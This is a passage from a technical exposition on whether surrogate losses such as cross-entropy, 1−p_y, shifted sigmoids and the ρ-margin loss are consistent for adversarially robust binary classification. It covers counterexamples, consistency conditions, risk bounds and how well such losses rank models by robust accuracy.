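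### Why no convex loss works on every distribution

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) allowed any function as a classifier, not just linear models. They found that a loss can be calibrated under attack only if $t=0$ does not minimise $\tfrac12\phi(t)+\tfrac12\phi(-t)$, the expected loss when both labels are equally likely. Every convex loss fails because convexity makes $t=0$ a minimiser. The plain sigmoid and ramp losses also fail because, for each of them, $\phi(t)+\phi(-t)$ is constant, so every $t$, including 0, is a minimiser.

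They also objected that the earlier papers counted a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses are inconsistent even without an attacker. If both labels are equally likely at a single point, a score of zero minimises the convex loss but has a 0-1 risk of 1 instead of 1/2. A fair test therefore has to count a score of zero as a prediction of one of the classes.

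The failure under attack remains after this change. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a version of the standard counterexample. Both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same small ball, so the input carries no information about the label. The attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

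Now let the score be $1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker moves positive examples away from the centre and negative examples onto it, so every prediction is wrong and the adversarial risk is 1. Each error has a logit margin of only $-1/n$, so the surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows. For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is the lowest possible surrogate risk on these data.

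| | Adversarial risk | Cross-entropy | $1-p_y$ | ρ-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=10$ | 1 | 0.744 | 0.525 | 1 |
| $n=100$ | 1 | 0.698 | 0.502 | 1 |
| $n=1000$ | 1 | 0.694 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Best possible | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Judged by cross-entropy or $1-p_y$, these classifiers become nearly perfect while the attacker continues to break every prediction.

The last column shows a loss that avoids the trap. The ρ-margin loss is a ramp that starts to fall only at the decision boundary:

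$$\phi_\rho(t)=\min\{1,\max\{0,\,1-t/\rho\}\}$$

This loss is 1 for every error and falls to 0 once the margin reaches $\rho$. A constant score of $\rho$ gives half the examples a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, so its average loss is 1/2, which is the minimum. The oscillating classifiers have scores near zero, so their loss is close to 1 for both labels. Their surrogate risk is therefore about twice the minimum, and they are no longer nearly optimal.

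### The condition for consistency

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this counterexample is the only obstacle. For continuous, nonnegative, decreasing losses that approach zero at large margins, a loss is consistent under attack on every distribution if and only if

$$\inf_t\;\tfrac12\phi(t)+\tfrac12\phi(-t)<\phi(0)$$

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, committing to either one must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero.

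| Loss | $\phi(0)$ | Lowest value at even odds | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| $1-p_y$ (sigmoid) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The proof replaces the attacker's separate choices with one worst-case version of the data, in which each point has moved by at most $\epsilon$. As classifiers approach the minimum adversarial surrogate risk, their ordinary (non-adversarial) surrogate risk on the moved data also approaches its minimum, and the moved points become, in the limit, the worst points for them as measured by the surrogate. Ordinary consistency then implies that their 0-1 risk on the moved data approaches its minimum.

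It remains to show that the moved points are also the worst for the 0-1 loss. They might not be if their scores were so close to zero that a tiny further rise in $\phi$ changed the prediction. The condition rules this out by keeping the best scores at least a fixed distance from zero, which is $\rho$ for the ρ-margin loss.

This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues that no continuous loss is consistent for linear models. A linear model cannot change its prediction in one place without changing it elsewhere, whereas the 2023 theorem allows any function.

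### What the condition implies for $1-p_y$

For two classes, $1-p_y$ fails because $1/(1+e^{t})+1/(1+e^{-t})=1$ for every score $t$. When both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is therefore 1/2 at every score, so minimising it doesn't push the score away from zero. Doubling the loss to make it an upper bound on the 0-1 loss doesn't change this.

The remedy is to shift the curve. Meunier and colleagues proposed

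$$\phi_\tau(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{t-\tau}},\qquad\tau>0$$

and conjectured that such losses are consistent, which the 2023 theorem confirmed. With $\tau=1$, a score of zero has a loss of 0.731 for either label, while a large score in either direction has an expected loss near 0.5. A program can implement the shift by subtracting $\tau$ from the true-class logit before the softmax and then computing $1-p_y$ as usual.

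The theorem applies when $1-p_y$ is the loss that training minimises, but MART and ARoW use it as a weight on a KL term. The counterexample can still be tried on those methods directly. With two classes, MART's boosted cross-entropy is twice the ordinary cross-entropy, so on the oscillating classifiers it approaches $2\log2$, its lowest possible average on these data. The clean and attacked probabilities both approach one half, so the KL divergence goes to zero. The MART loss therefore approaches its minimum while the adversarial risk stays at 1.

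This failure comes from the shape of cross-entropy near zero, which no weight on the KL term can change. The soft weight is at most 1 and multiplies a KL term that goes to zero, and a hard gate would multiply the same term. TRADES and ARoW fail on the same data for the same reason, since each combines a cross-entropy with a KL term that goes to zero. ARoW's weight was derived from an upper bound on adversarial risk, but that does not prevent the failure.

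### Data on which cross-entropy is consistent

Two classes with identical distributions inside one ball are unlike any real dataset. Frank (2024) studied losses whose lowest expected value is $\phi(0)$ when both classes are equally likely, such as cross-entropy and $1-p_y$. The paper showed that if the data have a density, such a loss is consistent for a given distribution exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique.

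"Essentially" means that two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. In the counterexample, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal. They never agree, so every classifier would have to be optimal for them to count as the same. The oscillating classifier has the highest possible adversarial risk, so the optimum is not essentially unique.

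A more natural example has two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions of the same width on a line. Cross-entropy is then consistent exactly when $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. With means at 0 and 2, for example, it is consistent for $\epsilon<1$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 1, the attacker can make the two classes look identical, and answering "positive" everywhere is as good as answering "negative" everywhere. If the distributions have the same centre but different widths, cross-entropy is consistent at every $\epsilon$. For some other distributions, the best robust classifier is never unique, however small the attack, and no general rule is yet known for telling these cases apart.

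Consistency concerns only the limit. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounds how far adversarial risk can be from its minimum when the surrogate risk is still some distance from its own. The simplest case is data with a best possible adversarial risk of zero, for instance because the classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)\le\frac{1}{\phi(0)}\times\text{(worst-case surrogate risk of }f)$$

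The factor is 2 for $1-p_y$, as in the inequality derived earlier for misclassified examples, and 1.44 for cross-entropy. So if the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1, the adversarial risk is at most 14.4%.

If some errors are unavoidable, a consistent loss still has a linear bound. The excess adversarial risk is at most the excess surrogate risk times

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-\inf_t\tfrac12(\phi(t)+\phi(-t))}$$

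This factor is about 105 for a sigmoid shifted by $\tau=0.1$, 11.3 for $\tau=1$ and 5.3 for $\tau=5$. But the slope of the loss at a score of zero falls from 0.197 at $\tau=1$ to 0.007 at $\tau=5$, so with a large shift, a new network whose scores start near zero would barely learn. The general factor is also not the best possible, since it is 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss, for which Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a factor of 1.

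Cross-entropy and $1-p_y$ also have linear bounds if, after the optimal attack, no input has two almost equally likely labels. If the more probable label always has a probability of at least 3/4, the factor is about 10.5 for $1-p_y$ and 20 for cross-entropy. Both factors grow without limit as the labels at some inputs get closer to equally likely. The smaller factor is not a reason to prefer $1-p_y$, because the factors multiply losses on different scales and don't account for how hard each loss is to minimise. Frank also gives a bound for data where inputs with exactly equally likely labels have zero probability but inputs with almost equally likely labels occur. For the two bell curves, this bound becomes useless as $\epsilon$ approaches half the distance between the means.

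### Ranking models by their surrogate loss

In practice, training stops well short of the minimum and researchers compare imperfect models, so consistency doesn't guarantee that the model with the lower surrogate risk is more robust. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked which losses always rank models correctly. Their results hold for any number of classes and cover both the usual ε-ball and attacks that divide a shared perturbation budget unevenly across images.

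Only the 0-1 loss, or a version of it multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that depends only on the label, always ranks models in the same order as robust accuracy. All correct predictions count equally towards robust accuracy, so they must count equally in the loss too. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a correct prediction grows more confident, so it ranks some pair of models in the wrong order.

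A model can have a lower surrogate loss than another and still have much lower robust accuracy. Suppose one model is barely right on every image, with its probability spread over ten classes like output A in the previous section, and another is barely wrong on every image, like output B. If no attack within the limit changes these outputs, the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 0%, even though the second has lower cross-entropy and lower $1-p_y$.

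Le and colleagues proved that a nearly complete reversal, which they call surrogate loss misalignment, is possible for every positive $\epsilon$ and a wide range of losses, including some that are consistent under attack. For example, with the ρ-margin loss at $\rho=1$ and 100 images, a model that gets every image right by a margin of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.99, while one that gets 98 wrong and two right by a wide margin has an average loss of 0.98. The linear bound still holds, but it is too loose to separate these models because both are far from the minimum.

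Their examples on trained networks are milder. They found pairs of CIFAR-10 models in which the model with lower classification error under their attack had higher cross-entropy. A lower adversarial training loss is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another, and researchers are right to report robust accuracy instead.

### More than two classes, and real networks

The theorems on consistency cover only two classes. The inconsistency results extend easily to ten, because a ten-class problem may contain images from just two classes. The network can then make the other eight probabilities arbitrarily small, and the two-class counterexample still works, so cross-entropy and $1-p_y$ are inconsistent with ten classes too. The consistency results need new proofs. A sigmoid shifted by $\tau$ has a natural ten-class version, but the two-class theorem does not show that this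 version is consistent, and an attack that maximises it may miss errors.

The theorems also assume unlimited data, an exact attack and freedom to choose any function. The last assumption matters even when the classes are well separated. Awasthi and colleagues placed two classes on separate line segments so that a linear classifier could have zero adversarial risk. Minimising the hinge, ramp, sigmoid or logistic loss over linear classifiers gave an adversarial risk between 7.0% and 7.8%. Minimising a ρ-margin loss with $\rho$ larger than the attack size gave zero risk, because some linear classifier also brought that loss to zero.

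They suggest that the lack of calibration may partly explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy in practice, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason for image classifiers. Two photographs of different objects nearly always differ by more than 16 brightness levels at some pixel, which is twice the usual perturbation limit. If that holds across the whole distribution, the best possible adversarial risk is zero, and cross-entropy is consistent for a sufficiently flexible network. The remaining errors would then have to come from limited data or capacity, or from imperfect optimisation, and a consistent loss would not necessarily fix these.
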